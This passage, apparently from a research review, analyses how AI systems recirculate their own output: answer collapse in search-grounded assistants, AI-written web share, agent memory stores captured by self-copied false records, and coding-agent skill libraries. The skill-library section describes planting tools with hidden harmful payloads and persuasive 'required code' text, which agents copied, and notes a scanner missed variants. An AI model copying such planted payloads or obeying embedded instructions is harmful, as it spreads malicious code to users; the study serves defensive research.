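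A comparison question counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things, and an open question did if GPT-5.2 judged all ten answer pairs it checked to be paraphrases. By this definition, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse, including runs with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 8% already met this definition in the first round, before the model had read any self-authored article. When Druck and Smith added no such articles, collapse didn't occur.

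Collapse is a loss of variety, and a collapsed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but it can be arbitrary. In one run of a question about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none at the end. In nine runs of the question about streamers, different names remained each time.

Replacing a single reference with a self-authored article raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from 3% to 23%. Replacing all the references at once raised it to 29%.

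The reason seems to be that the models relied heavily on these articles. In the first round that mixed self-authored and original references, answers to comparison questions cited the self-authored ones 38.9% of the time. Among the original references, they cited AI-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time, so AI authorship alone doesn't explain the preference for self-authored references.

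Self-authored articles also scored higher for directness, relevance and organisation, so Druck and Smith repeated the comparison using only references with top marks in all three. The gap shrank but remained large, at 38.2% versus 13.3%. In a regression that controlled for eight quality scores, self-authorship still added about 26 percentage points.

These controls don't settle why the preference exists. The model may favour its own style, or it may favour an article for reaching the conclusion it would have reached anyway. To separate these explanations, Druck and Smith suggest adding a self-written article with a different answer, or giving one model another model's articles.

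The preference corresponds to a high copy probability, but the experiment doesn't yield a reproduction number, because R would have to include how often someone publishes an article based on an answer. Here a new article appeared every round whatever the model had read, so self-authored articles couldn't die out. There was also no clean inflow, because Druck and Smith left out new outside content to avoid adding too many free parameters. With ten original references, self-authored articles would make up about three quarters of the Search pool by the last round. Adding human-written articles at different rates would test whether there is a threshold rate at which collapse stops.

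On the real web, an article also has to compete with many other pages before an assistant reads it, and few articles will answer a user's exact question as directly as the simulated ones did. Both differences should weaken the loop. But many people may publish articles based on one assistant's answers at the same time, and some will rewrite the text themselves, which hides its origin from AI detectors but keeps the assistant's answer. The simulations show that such a loop can remove variety quickly once it closes, but how often it closes in practice is still unknown.

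### How much of the web AI writes

The best current estimate is that about 50% of new online articles are mainly AI-written. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* uses 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Averaged over three AI detectors, the mainly AI-written share was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, and it had been close to 50% for five quarters. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release. Graphite is a marketing firm, so independent estimates are useful.

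Estimates of the AI-written share of web text depend on what researchers count. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new websites from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, about 35% of them were wholly or partly AI-written, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) and a larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), instead measure the share of all pages, old and new, in Common Crawl.

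| What the study counts | Date | AI share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English-language articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
| New websites, wholly or partly AI-written | Mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| All English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% | Pew Research Center |
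| All English-only pages, corrected for detector errors | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| All pages in any language, corrected for detector errors | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |

The gap between 10% and 33% is surprisingly large for two studies that sampled the same archive a month apart and used the same detector. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector, corrected for the AI text that detectors miss, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters. These choices may explain part of the difference. A weakness of Pew's figure for newer pages is that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date.

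None of these percentages is the contaminated share for a particular error, because most AI-written pages don't contain that error. They also don't show how much AI text reaches a model. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text is on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. A search engine or training set that favours well-connected sites would therefore take in less AI text than the overall share suggests.

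The evidence on what assistants read is inconsistent. Graphite reports that articles written mainly by AI largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Yet Druck and Smith classified as AI-written 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. The type of question may matter, since the share was 46% for comparisons, which marketers have good reason to target, and 28% for open questions.

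In Wang's calibration, the projected 74% for April 2025 refers to new pages with any AI-written or AI-modified text. Dolezal and colleagues also counted partly AI-written sites, but their figure for mid-2025 is 35%, less than half as high. More importantly, the AI share measured by Graphite has stopped growing. If we set the growth rate to zero in Wang's formula, the text side of R² is one, but R is still 1.94 because of the assumed rates for models. The calibration would therefore put the web well above the threshold even if AI text weren't spreading.

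The plateau isn't evidence of an R below one either, because contamination also levels off above the threshold once clean hosts run short. Graphite suspects a simpler reason, that publishers found AI-written articles did badly in search.

### A threshold for publishing itself

Generative search could also change the web by making publishing less worthwhile. Website owners have long let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers. When an engine answers the question itself, the reader doesn't visit the page. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) defines the *extraction rate*, e, as the fraction of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back.

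When the extraction rate rises, the supply of pages that engines can read gets worse in three ways. Publishers earn less from visits, so they produce less. Some publishers block the engines' crawlers, and the best publishers leave first because they gain most from subscriptions or licences, while leaving costs every publisher the same. Publishers also switch to content that goes out of date quickly, such as live data, because engines extract most from pages that stay useful.

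If N is the volume of readable content and K the most that the web could sustain, then

$$N' = n(e)\,N\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - \lambda(e)\,N$$

where n(e) is the rate at which publishers' income pays for new content and λ(e) the rate at which old content loses its value. As the extraction rate rises, n falls and λ rises. Content survives only if n is greater than λ, and its volume then settles at K(1 − λ/n). This is the SIS equation with n/λ in place of R, except that here the quantity above its threshold is the one that people want to keep.

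For example, let n = 0.5(1 − e) and λ = 0.1 + 0.1e per year, and suppose that publishers begin to block crawlers at an extraction rate of 70%. The two rates are equal at e = 2/3, so the content dies out before a single publisher leaves. The outcome depends on what the engines try to maximise:

| Who sets the extraction rate | Rate | Surviving volume, as a share of K |
|---|---|---|
| A traditional search engine that sends every reader to the source | 0% | 80% |
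| One engine that maximises its long-run payoff | 42% | 51% |
| Four such engines with equal shares of the queries | 56% | 29% |
| One engine that maximises its payoff at each moment | 70% | 0% |

Four engines extract more than a single engine would because each keeps the full gain from its own extraction but bears only a quarter of the later loss. Peyronnet proves that, under a condition on how quickly extraction reduces the content's value, the extraction rate approaches but does not cross the threshold as the number of far-sighted engines grows. If engines care only about the present and there are enough of them, they extract everything.

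This model doesn't include the spread of errors, so a web could fall below the publishing threshold without containing a single false statement, or stay above it while badly contaminated. The two problems are still linked through the inflow of clean text. If human publishers produce less while AI-written pages remain cheap, the independent share of new text falls, even if each contaminated page causes no more copies than before.

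Some measurements fit parts of the model. Peyronnet cites a study in which Google's AI Overviews reduced traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%, and another in which about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restricted AI crawlers, compared with 10% of the top million. But the prediction of complete extinction depends on assuming that new content grows in proportion to what already exists. Governments, universities and hobbyists publish for reasons other than search traffic. If they kept adding pages at a steady rate, the volume would shrink towards a low level instead of zero, and the threshold would blur, just as the contamination threshold does with a steady supply of seeds.

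## An agent that answers from notes it wrote itself

An experimenter can log every reading and every copy in a store that one agent both writes and reads, whereas nobody has measured how often models copy errors from the web. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this logging over several thousand runs in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*.

### The experiment

An agent answers one question over and over, such as what revenue a company reported. Chen and colleagues invented both the company and the figure, so no model could have learned the answer in training. The store begins with ten records. Some give the true figure, and the rest give a false one that differs by one digit. At each step, the software picks eight records at random, the agent reads them and answers the question, and the software adds the answer to the store. A run lasts 150 steps and ends with 160 records. The store is append-only,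 and the prompt contains no warning about errors. There is no attacker, so every false record added after the start comes from the agent.

The main experiment tested five models, ranging from 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 44 invented topics each. Nine of the ten starting records were false. A run counted as a takeover if at least half of the final store was false.

An agent that knows nothing about a company has no reason to believe one record over nine, so a takeover from this start doesn't show that a model reasons badly. It does help show how the store's final state depends on how the model copies.

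### The copy function and its threshold

The copy function gives the probability of a false answer for each number of false records among the eight that the agent has just read. Chen and colleagues counted these probabilities directly from the logs:

| Model | 1 of 8 false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs ending in takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
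| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | too few readings | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

To derive a threshold, suppose that only a small share f of the store is false. A search that returns k records then includes one false record with a probability of about kf, and hardly ever includes two. If the agent copies a lone false record with probability γ₁, the next record is false with probability kfγ₁. The contaminated share rises if this is larger than f, so the condition for growth is

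$$R = k\gamma_1 > 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma_1 > \frac{1}{k}$$

The product kγ₁ is the reproduction number of a similar store that drops one old record at random for every new one. If that store holds n records, each record stays for n steps on average and each search returns it with probability k/n, so the agent reads it k times on average. The actual store drops nothing, but its contaminated share still rises when kγ₁ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. With eight records per search, the critical copy probability is 0.125.

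The study's software uses a more general formula for the critical copy probability, 1/k + r/w, where w is the number of records written per step and r describes the retirement of old ones. The second term follows if r is the chance that a false record disappears each time a search returns it. Each step then adds wkfγ₁ false records and removes rkf. The false share f stays constant if the difference equals wf, which keeps pace with the growth of the store. Dividing by wkf gives γ₁ = 1/k + r/w.

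Retiring records at random would leave the threshold at 1/k, because it removes true and false records in proportion to their numbers. The paper also states that the threshold moves when w is above one, but in the formula w has no effect unless r is above zero. In every reported run, the agent wrote one record per step and retired none, so the threshold is 0.125 for all of them.

### Testing the threshold on real facts

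Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each false record named another real capital. Granite and Ministral each went through every fact five times, starting with one in ten records false.

In 353 of these 360 runs, the threshold correctly predicted whether the contaminated share would end above or below its starting value. The abstract accurately describes this as predicting the direction of drift. The software only checks whether the final share is higher than the starting share, so the result does not support a figure caption's claim that the threshold predicts which extreme a run reaches. A run that went from 10% to 15% would count as growth although it ended near neither extreme.

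The test was also easier than the 98% figure suggests. Only 19 of the 360 runs ended in takeover, so always predicting a fall could have been right up to 95% of the time. And the copy probability came from the same run whose direction it was used to predict, so the test doesn't show that an operator could forecast the direction of a new store.

A model's prior knowledge affects the outcome by changing the copy probability. Chen and colleagues measured this knowledge by asking each question with an empty store. When all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the error 71% of the time for the third of cases they knew least about, and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. For invented facts, the rate was 100%. When nine in ten of the starting records were false, 17% of the real-fact runs ended in takeover, compared with 76% of the invented-fact runs by the same two models.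 Takeover rates for invented facts therefore overstate the danger for facts that a model partly knows.

### Two outcomes and a ceiling

In the main experiment, 39 of the 220 runs ended with a contaminated share of at most 31%, and 173 ended with at least 51%. Only eight runs (3.6%) fell in between, compared with the 20.6% expected if final shares were spread evenly. The cut-offs came from an earlier batch of 15 runs, none of which had ended between them. The average final share was 79%, but only 8% of runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

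The space between these two humps empties only if the agent copies more readily when it reads more false records. True-or-false answers alone don't produce the humps. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a script that ignored the store and answered falsely 30% of the time, 113 of 300 runs fell between them.

An append-only store never deletes the one true record it started with, so at most 159 of the 160 final records, or 99.4%, can be false. In the first batch, four of the seven takeovers ended within two records of this limit. More generally, if a store started with m true records and now holds n records in total, its contaminated share can't exceed (n − m)/n.

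A contaminated store can hold more true records than a low score on single attempts suggests. If 90% of a large store is false, a search that returns eight records still has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of including at least one true record. Chen and colleagues built stores with known contaminated shares and put each question to four models eight times, with a new search every time. At a share of 90%, Gemma answered correctly on 19% of single attempts, but it answered 63% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. A user who asks only once still probably gets the wrong answer.

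Larger models were no less prone to takeover. From the same start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in takeover on all 20 topics and GPT-4o on 14 of 20. Chen and colleagues had predicted a combined rate below 50%, partly because the largest of the five smaller models had the fewest takeovers. When the facts are invented, though, a larger model has no extra knowledge to check the store against.

### Drifting towards the truth and ending in takeover

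If a store is 90% false and the agent's next answer has less than a 90% chance of being false, the contaminated share falls on average. Chen and colleagues calculated that this was true of every model except Qwen. Yet 68% to 82% of the runs with each of the other four models ended in takeover.

Gemma's average share fell from 90% to 72%, even though its median run ended at 99%. The average fell because a minority of runs nearly cleared. The same happened with the other three, whose averages also ended below 90% although the share rose in most runs.

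Gemma's copy function suggests why false records take over in some runs and not in others. When seven of the eight retrieved records are false, Gemma answers falsely 93% of the time, but with six false records it does so only 10% of the time. At first the store holds a single true record, so every search returns at least seven false ones. The outcome depends largely on whether Gemma writes a second true record while the store is still small enough for searches to return both. Gemma has about a one in three chance of doing so within ten steps, and 14 of its 44 runs avoided takeover.

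In two of these runs, the first search returned seven false records. In one, Gemma answered with the truth, went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps, and ended with 7% false records. In the other, its first answer was false, and it never wrote the truth.

Chen and colleagues found that the direction of change after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the first 15 runs, and that waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction. They had attributed this to each new record changing the share less than the one before, but withdrew that explanation because, if that were the only cause, a store could still have reached either extreme until step 49. The need for an early second true record would explain at least part of the pattern.

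A simulation of the loop replaced the model with the measured probabilities to test whether the copy function is enough to produce these outcomes. For all five models, the simulated takeover rate was within nine percentage points of the observed rate. This accuracy required measurements on many topics, since a first version based on three random seeds was far off, as a later section discusses.

### Where the average copy function fails

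The simulations succeeded for stores that started with nine false records in ten. Other starts don't fit nearly as well. Chen and colleagues ran Gemma on 20 topics from each of three cleaner starts:

| False records among the first ten | Runs ending in takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 9 | 68% (44 runs) |

Nearly all the runs from the first three starts should have cleared, given Gemma's measured copy function. A copy probability of 3% for a lone false record gives an R of 8 × 0.03 = 0.24. When a run starts with five false records, searches return three to five of them, and Gemma's measured copy probability at those counts is still only 3% to 4%.

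Differences between topics could explain this. A store that false records are taking over soon returns almost nothing else, so most of the readings with few false records came from stores that were clearing. If some errors are much easier to copy than others, the measured average leaves out most of the easily copied ones. The R of 0.24 would then describe the topics that clear and miss those with an R above one, much as averaging over general and narrow notes did in the earlier example.

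The study contains some evidence for this explanation. The threshold worked well on real facts when each run was judged by its own copy probability. The spread of outcomes also barely depended on the size of the starting store, although a larger store should average out chance variation, but not differences between topics. If the runs had differed only by chance, starting with 80 records instead of 10 should have reduced the spread by a factor of 2.8, but it shrank by a factor of only 1.07. Chen and colleagues conclude that successive answers in a run aren't independent, but they don't determine why.

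The table also doesn't fit a single boundary share, because runs from every start reached both outcomes. No run from the three cleaner starts ended in the middle, so the two humps are real, but they probably reflect differences between topics as well as chance early in the runs.

### True records, a consistency check and marks of origin

Chen and colleagues next tried to prevent takeovers. They replaced some of the agent's 150 answers with verified true records, which they call grounding and which acts as a clean inflow. From the usual start with nine false records, each setting had 15 runs:

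| Number of true records | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% takeovers | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Without any true records, 47% of runs ended in takeover. Five true records at the start cut that rate by more than half, but 45 at the end, 30% of everything written, did not lower it. One run changes these rates by seven percentage points, so the smaller differences could be chance. A repeat with 220 runs per setting and 45, 75 or 120 true records confirmed that early records work best and late ones worst.

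Dilution accounts for part of the difference. Each true record added to a store of n records multiplies the contaminated share by n/(n + 1). Adding fifteen true records at the start expands the store from 10 to 25 records and lowers the contaminated share from 90% to 36%. Adding fifteen at the end expands it from 145 to 160 and lowers the share by less than a tenth of its value. The agent can also read and copy the early records for the rest of the run. In an append-only store, the timing of clean records therefore matters as well as their share.

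The second measure was a consistency gate, which admits an answer only if it agrees with the majority of the retrieved records. The gate helped or did no harm in all five models when one starting record in ten was false, but it made all five worse when nine in ten were false. On seven new topics, three models had average final shares of 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, and all three ended at about 99.3% with it.

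The gate fails because it can check new records only against the store. If most retrieved records are false, it admits every copy of the error and rejects every correction. If the original true record is the only true one left in a store of roughly 150, the final share of false records is 99.3% or slightly more. In effect, the gate makes any model copy the majority, including one that would otherwise have cleared the error from the store. Chen and colleagues tested only this simple rule. They note that deployed systems may also weigh how recent or useful a record is, or compare it only with records of the same type, and that their result may not apply to those systems.

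Chen and colleagues expected marks showing where each record came from to reduce contamination in stores that started mostly false, but the marks did so in only two of five models. The copy probability fell sharply in some models, in one case from 80% to 22%, and rose in others, in one case from 31% to 58%. The marks helped only when they were related to whether a record was true. A note from the agent itself is right about as often as the records it read, so knowing who wrote it does little to help judge whether it is true. Randomly shuffled marks left the store 86% false, which was closer to the result with misleading marks than to the midpoint between the results with misleading and accurate marks.

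### When searches rank by similarity

Agents in practical use usually rank their notes by similarity to the question instead of picking them at random. The ranking uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When Chen and colleagues switched to such a ranking, takeovers fell from 53% of runs to 3% if one in ten of the store's initial records was false, but rose from about 90% to 100% if nine in ten were.

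Random searches draw a new sample at every step, so a minority record keeps getting chances to influence the agent. In a preliminary check, a ranked search returned the same eight records at 59 consecutive steps. The agent then rereads those eight and rarely sees its newer records. A new false record outside the top eight has an R near zero, whatever the copy probability, while one among the eight can cause a copy at every step. The formula kγ₁ assumes that all records are equally likely to be retrieved, so it doesn't apply to a ranked store.

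Better ranking wouldn't have picked out the true records in this experiment. The question doesn't contain the revenue figure, so a true record and one with a wrong digit match it almost equally well. Two methods that compare words or short strings of letters scored them identically and returned the oldest records.

Chen and colleagues suspected that a takeover can develop only if the number of false records the agent sees varies from step to step. They tested this by fixing some of the eight places and filling the others at random. Takeover occurred in 45% of runs with no fixed places, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with eight. The explanation failed the criterion they had set in advance, which required a steady fall. But the rise between four and six fixed places is a difference of only one run in 20, so the test is very weak evidence either way.

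The agent also received exactly the same question every time. In an office, different employees' questions about expenses would retrieve different notes, so a ranked store there is probably less rigid than this one.

### Stores that overwrite their records

Many agents revise or replace their notes instead of only adding to them. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who model a fixed set of memory entries that an agent updates or replaces. Yang's group focuses on the share of entries that are wrong in the long run, which they measured on two collections of agent tasks.

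Such a steady share arises, for example, if the agent spoils 2% of its correct entries and repairs 18% of its wrong ones in each round. The wrong share then settles at 2/(2 + 18) = 10% from any starting point. Overwriting lets the agent repair wrong records, which an append-only store can only dilute. But it also removes the ceiling on contamination, because the last true record can disappear.

A steady long-run share doesn't rule out a distribution with two peaks either. As with majority copying, an overwriting store can stay mostly clean or mostly wrong for a long time, and the long-run average would then match neither state.

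Evidence from other systems suggests that routine updates remove few errors. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted facts in the memory of a model that works with text and images, and 80% of them remained at the end of the dialogue. Of the answers that then went wrong, 97% quoted the distorted record. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. *KEEPER* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly rewrite a text summary of what has happened so far. It distinguishes false claims that survive each rewrite from those that return after a correction, so correcting an error once may not remove it permanently.

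An error can also bypass the memory by affecting later questions in a conversation. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), repairing the memory updates worked better than repairing only this second route, and repairing both almost eliminated the remaining errors.

### Errors in rules drawn from past work

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found signs of the same loop in an agent that plans routes for a car and stores its own imperfect plans as examples. The agent performed worse than an otherwise identical agent given error-free examples.

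Agents can also store general rules they infer from their work. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how such a rule can return after it is deleted. An agent follows a faulty rule, the software records what the agent did, and the agent later infers the same rule from that record. They call this *error reproduction*. In a count of R, a wrong rule therefore has offspring by two routes, direct reading and the records of actions it influenced.

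They compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of household, shopping and science tasks, with three language models. The table gives the success rate on separate test tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set:

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Records of past attempts | 54% |
| Inferred rules | 49% |
| Records and rules | 49% |
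| Records only, with temporary rules that it discards after each task | 60% |

Agents that kept both records and rules did worse than agents that kept only records in seven of the nine combinations. With Llama-4-Scout, agents that kept both solved 7% of the science tasks, compared with 20% for agents with records alone and 9% for agents with no memory. On average, every kind of memory was still better than none, so the harm from stored errors didn't outweigh the benefits of experience. Unlike the agent with the revenue question, these agents also store whether each attempt succeeded, which gives them evidence from outside their own notes.

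The agent in the last row discarded rules, but it also used earlier results to choose how to draw on its records for each task, which could explain part of its advantage. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between older rules and newer ones, as we would expect if errors reproduce. But an agent can make the same mistake twice without copying it, and we can't tell from success rates alone how many new errors each old one caused.

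## Coding agents that write and reuse their own tools

Programming agents can store working code as well as facts. An agent that has fixed a bug might save the small program it wrote to run the project's tests. Researchers call a stored tool a skill, and a collection of them a skill library. For each new task, a search returns the stored tools whose descriptions are most similar to it. The agent may use one of them, or write a new tool modelled on them and add it to the library. Some systems store written instructions instead of code, but the loop is the same.

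Self-written skills don't always help. *SoK* (2026), an overview of skill libraries, cites a benchmark in which agents with self-written skills scored 1.3 percentage points lower on average than agents with none. It contrasts this with Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that stores a tool only after it has worked in the game. But a tool that passes such a test can still contain errors or harmful code.

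### One round of copying

Wu and colleagues planted eight tools of this kind in a library with 232 harmless ones. Each planted tool worked as described but also contained a harmful payload, surrounded by text that presented it as a required part of the code. For each task, the software showed the agent the five best-matching tools as text but didn't let it run them, so the payload could spread only if the agent copied it into a new tool. Any spread was within one agent's library, unlike the attacks in the next section, which pass from agent to agent.

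The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. The team used the 153 whose descriptions mentioned things like running tests or reading source code, and asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each. Depending on the model, the agent added a contaminated tool in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, so eight seeds led to 31 to 64 new contaminated tools.

Each of these percentages is the product of two rates. Searches returned at least one planted tool in 78.4% of tasks with every model, because the search doesn't depend on the model. Once the agent had read a planted tool, the probability that it copied the payload ranged from 25.9% for GPT-OSS to 53.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without the text around the payload, DeepSeek copied the payload in 11.1% of tasks instead of 41.8%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary bugs, which don't come with instructions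 to copy them.

Contamination rates varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek added a contaminated tool in 25.8% of all 500 tasks, but in 84% of those from pytest, a testing program, and in none of those from SymPy, an algebra library. When Wu and colleagues rewrote only the descriptions of the planted tools to suit one type of task, Qwen3's rate reached 86.7%, although on just 15 tasks. DeepSeek's rate also rose to 60.1% when the planted tools competed with 64 harmless tools instead of 232.

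### Five rounds without the planted tools

The team removed the planted tools after the first round and ran five more rounds to find out whether the copies could keep spreading on their own. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks again. The software then replaced a random half of the library with tools chosen at random from those the agent had just written.

Wu and colleagues predict the outcome from the Galton–Watson process described at the start, with the formula

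$$R = c \times q \times \phi$$

Here c is the copy probability, q is the number of retrievals per round, and φ is the persistence (the fraction of new tools that reach the next round's library). The team measured q by adding each contaminated tool from the first round separately to the original library and counting how many of the 153 tasks it was retrieved for.

They compare this prediction with the observed average growth per round in the share of tasks that produce a contaminated tool. To calculate the observed growth, they divide the last round's share by the first round's and take the fifth root.

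| Model | c | q | φ | Predicted R | Observed growth per round | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.145 | 6.4 |
| Gemma4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.035 | 4.3 |
| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.983 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.871 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.496 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.457 | 12.1 |

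Every prediction is above one, yet contamination grew with only two of the six models. With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced a contaminated tool rose from about 35% to 68%, so removing the attacker's tools clearly didn't stop the spread. With Gemma4, it rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, a difference of seven or eight tasks out of 153, which could be due to chance.

The predictions are between 1.5 and 12 times too high, and only DeepSeek's is more than seven times too high, although Wu and colleagues describe them as roughly ten times too high. Dividing all the predictions by ten wouldn't fix them, because Qwen3's would drop to 0.73, which implies a decline, while its contamination nearly doubled. The formula also ranks the models incorrectly, since DeepSeek has the third-highest prediction but the steepest observed fall.

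### Why the predictions were too high

For Qwen3, the comparison itself is part of the problem. A share of tasks can't exceed 100%, so a share that starts at 35% can grow on average by at most a factor of 1.24 per round over five rounds, however large R is.

Contamination was also no longer rare after a single round. The published rates imply that about 48 contaminated tools entered Qwen3's library of 232. At an R of 7.33, they would add about 350 more in the next round, but the library had room for only 116 new tools of any kind. The prediction could still be right for the situation R describes, one contaminated tool in an otherwise clean library, but the experiment never tested it.

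The predictions for DeepSeek and MiniMax failed for a different reason. After the planted tools were gone, none of the 765 searches (153 tasks in each of five rounds) returned a contaminated tool that either model had written, so R was zero for both. For each of the other four models, between 287 and 741 searches returned such a tool.

In the two models with observed values of 0.457 and 0.496, contamination fell to almost nothing immediately, and taking the fifth root spreads that one drop over five rounds. The values therefore aren't really rates of decline. If the test had lasted ten rounds and ended with the same share, DeepSeek's value would have been 0.68.

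This is puzzling because DeepSeek's contaminated tools were easy to find in isolation, with an average of 12.3 searches returning each one. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the crowding mentioned earlier, in which DeepSeek's narrow tools competed with each other for places in the search results. Clean tools that DeepSeek had written for the same tasks may have displaced the contaminated ones, but the team leaves testing this to future work. Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote more general tools, which matched many tasks and so competed less.

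Even so, a count of exactly zero is surprising, because the tasks were the same in every round and a tool written for one task should match it closely when it comes up again. To explain the zero, crowding would have to keep every contaminated tool out of the top five search results even for its own task. A record of which tools those searches returned would show whether that happened.

Copying didn't weaken in later rounds. In the four models whose searches returned contaminated tools, the copy probability was 1.01 to 1.44 times as high for the agent's own contaminated tools as for the planted ones, possibly because later searches returned several contaminated tools together. For example, two independent chances of 44% each would give Qwen3 a 69% chance of copying, and the measured rate was 63%.

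*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared how two models built skill libraries without an attacker. GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly compact library and used its skills often, while the weaker GPT-4o collected more, narrower skills and seldom reused them. A compact library of general skills is more useful, but the model would also read an error in one of those skills more often.

### Does faster replacement cross a threshold?

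In another test with DeepSeek, Wu and colleagues varied the fraction of the library that the software replaced in each round. With 25% replaced, the share of tasks with a new contaminated tool stayed at its first-round level. With 50% replaced, it levelled off at about 53%. With 75% replaced, it reached 60.1% in the fifth round and was still rising. Wu and colleagues call these replacement rates subcritical, critical and supercritical, and describe a sharp transition between them.

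The planted tools apparently stayed in the library throughout this test. At a replacement rate of 50%, DeepSeek's contamination collapsed when the team removed them, and the 53% plateau matches the run in which they remained. Planted tools that stay in the library keep contamination going at any value of R, so the test can't show at what replacement rate the copies begin to sustain themselves.

The plateau, too, can be explained without a critical balance. As contaminated tools built up, the share of searches that returned at least one of them rose from 78% towards 100%. In the first experiment, DeepSeek copied the payload in 53.3% of the cases where a search returned a contaminated tool, so once nearly every search returns one, about 53% of tasks should produce a new contaminated tool.

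The theory gives no reason to expect a threshold here. Suppose the library holds N tools, not counting the planted ones, and the agent writes m new tools per round. If the software replaces a fraction r of the library, it admits rN of the m new tools, so φ = rN/m. An admitted tool then stays for 1/r rounds on average. The formula of Wu and colleagues counts its copies in one round only. Over the tool's whole stay,

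$$R = c \times q \times \frac{rN}{m} \times \frac{1}{r} = \frac{c\,q\,N}{m}$$

and the replacement rate cancels out. Faster replacement admits more copies but also removes each of them sooner. It changes how quickly contamination grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens.

This holds as long as the agent writes enough tools to fill the free places. At a replacement rate of 75%, DeepSeek wrote too few, and harmless tools filled the rest, which should have lowered R. By the same calculation, the values of R in the table, which are for a replacement rate of 50%, should be twice as high, because a tool stays for two rounds on average. This puts the predictions even further from what happened.

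The evidence for a transition therefore comes from three settings of one model, each observed for five rounds. The library turned over little more than once at the slowest replacement rate and almost four times at the fastest, so the slowest run had less opportunity to change. The gap between 53% and 60.1% is about 11 tasks out of 153, which chance could easily produce. A better test would remove the planted tools, use a model such as Qwen3, whose copies do turn up in searches, and run each replacement rate for the same number of turnovers.

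### Defences against each factor

Wu and colleagues propose two defences, which act on different factors in the formula. One, the counter-prompt, lowers the copy probability, c, by instructing the agent to distrust text that presents code as required and not to copy such code unless the task needs it. With this instruction, no model added a contaminated tool in more than 1.3% of the 153 tasks, and no model completed significantly fewer tasks. Even by the formula's high estimates, this would stop the spread. For Qwen3, R over a tool's whole stay would fall from 14.7 to about 0.55.

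The wording matters, since a general warning to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 30%. Disguised versions of the planted text didn't get past the full instruction, but the tests didn't include an attacker who knows the instruction and designs the text to defeat it. The instruction also gives no obvious protection against an ordinary bug, since it mainly targets written demands for copying.

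The other defence is a quarantine, which lowers the number of retrievals, q, to zero. The software stores every tool the agent writes in a separate area that searches don't cover. Searches return only tools that a curator has approved with a digital signature. Wu and colleagues support this with a proof instead of an experiment. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that the model can't read quarantined tools any other way.

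A complete quarantine removes the loop, but it also stops the agent from building on its own work. A reviewer would probably release some of the new tools. R would then be its old value multiplied by the share of contaminated tools that the reviewer misses. With the estimate of 14.7 for Qwen3, the reviewer would have to catch more than 93% of them to bring R below 1. A standard code scanner caught 85% of the contaminated tools that agents wrote, but only 7% after a small change to the payload.

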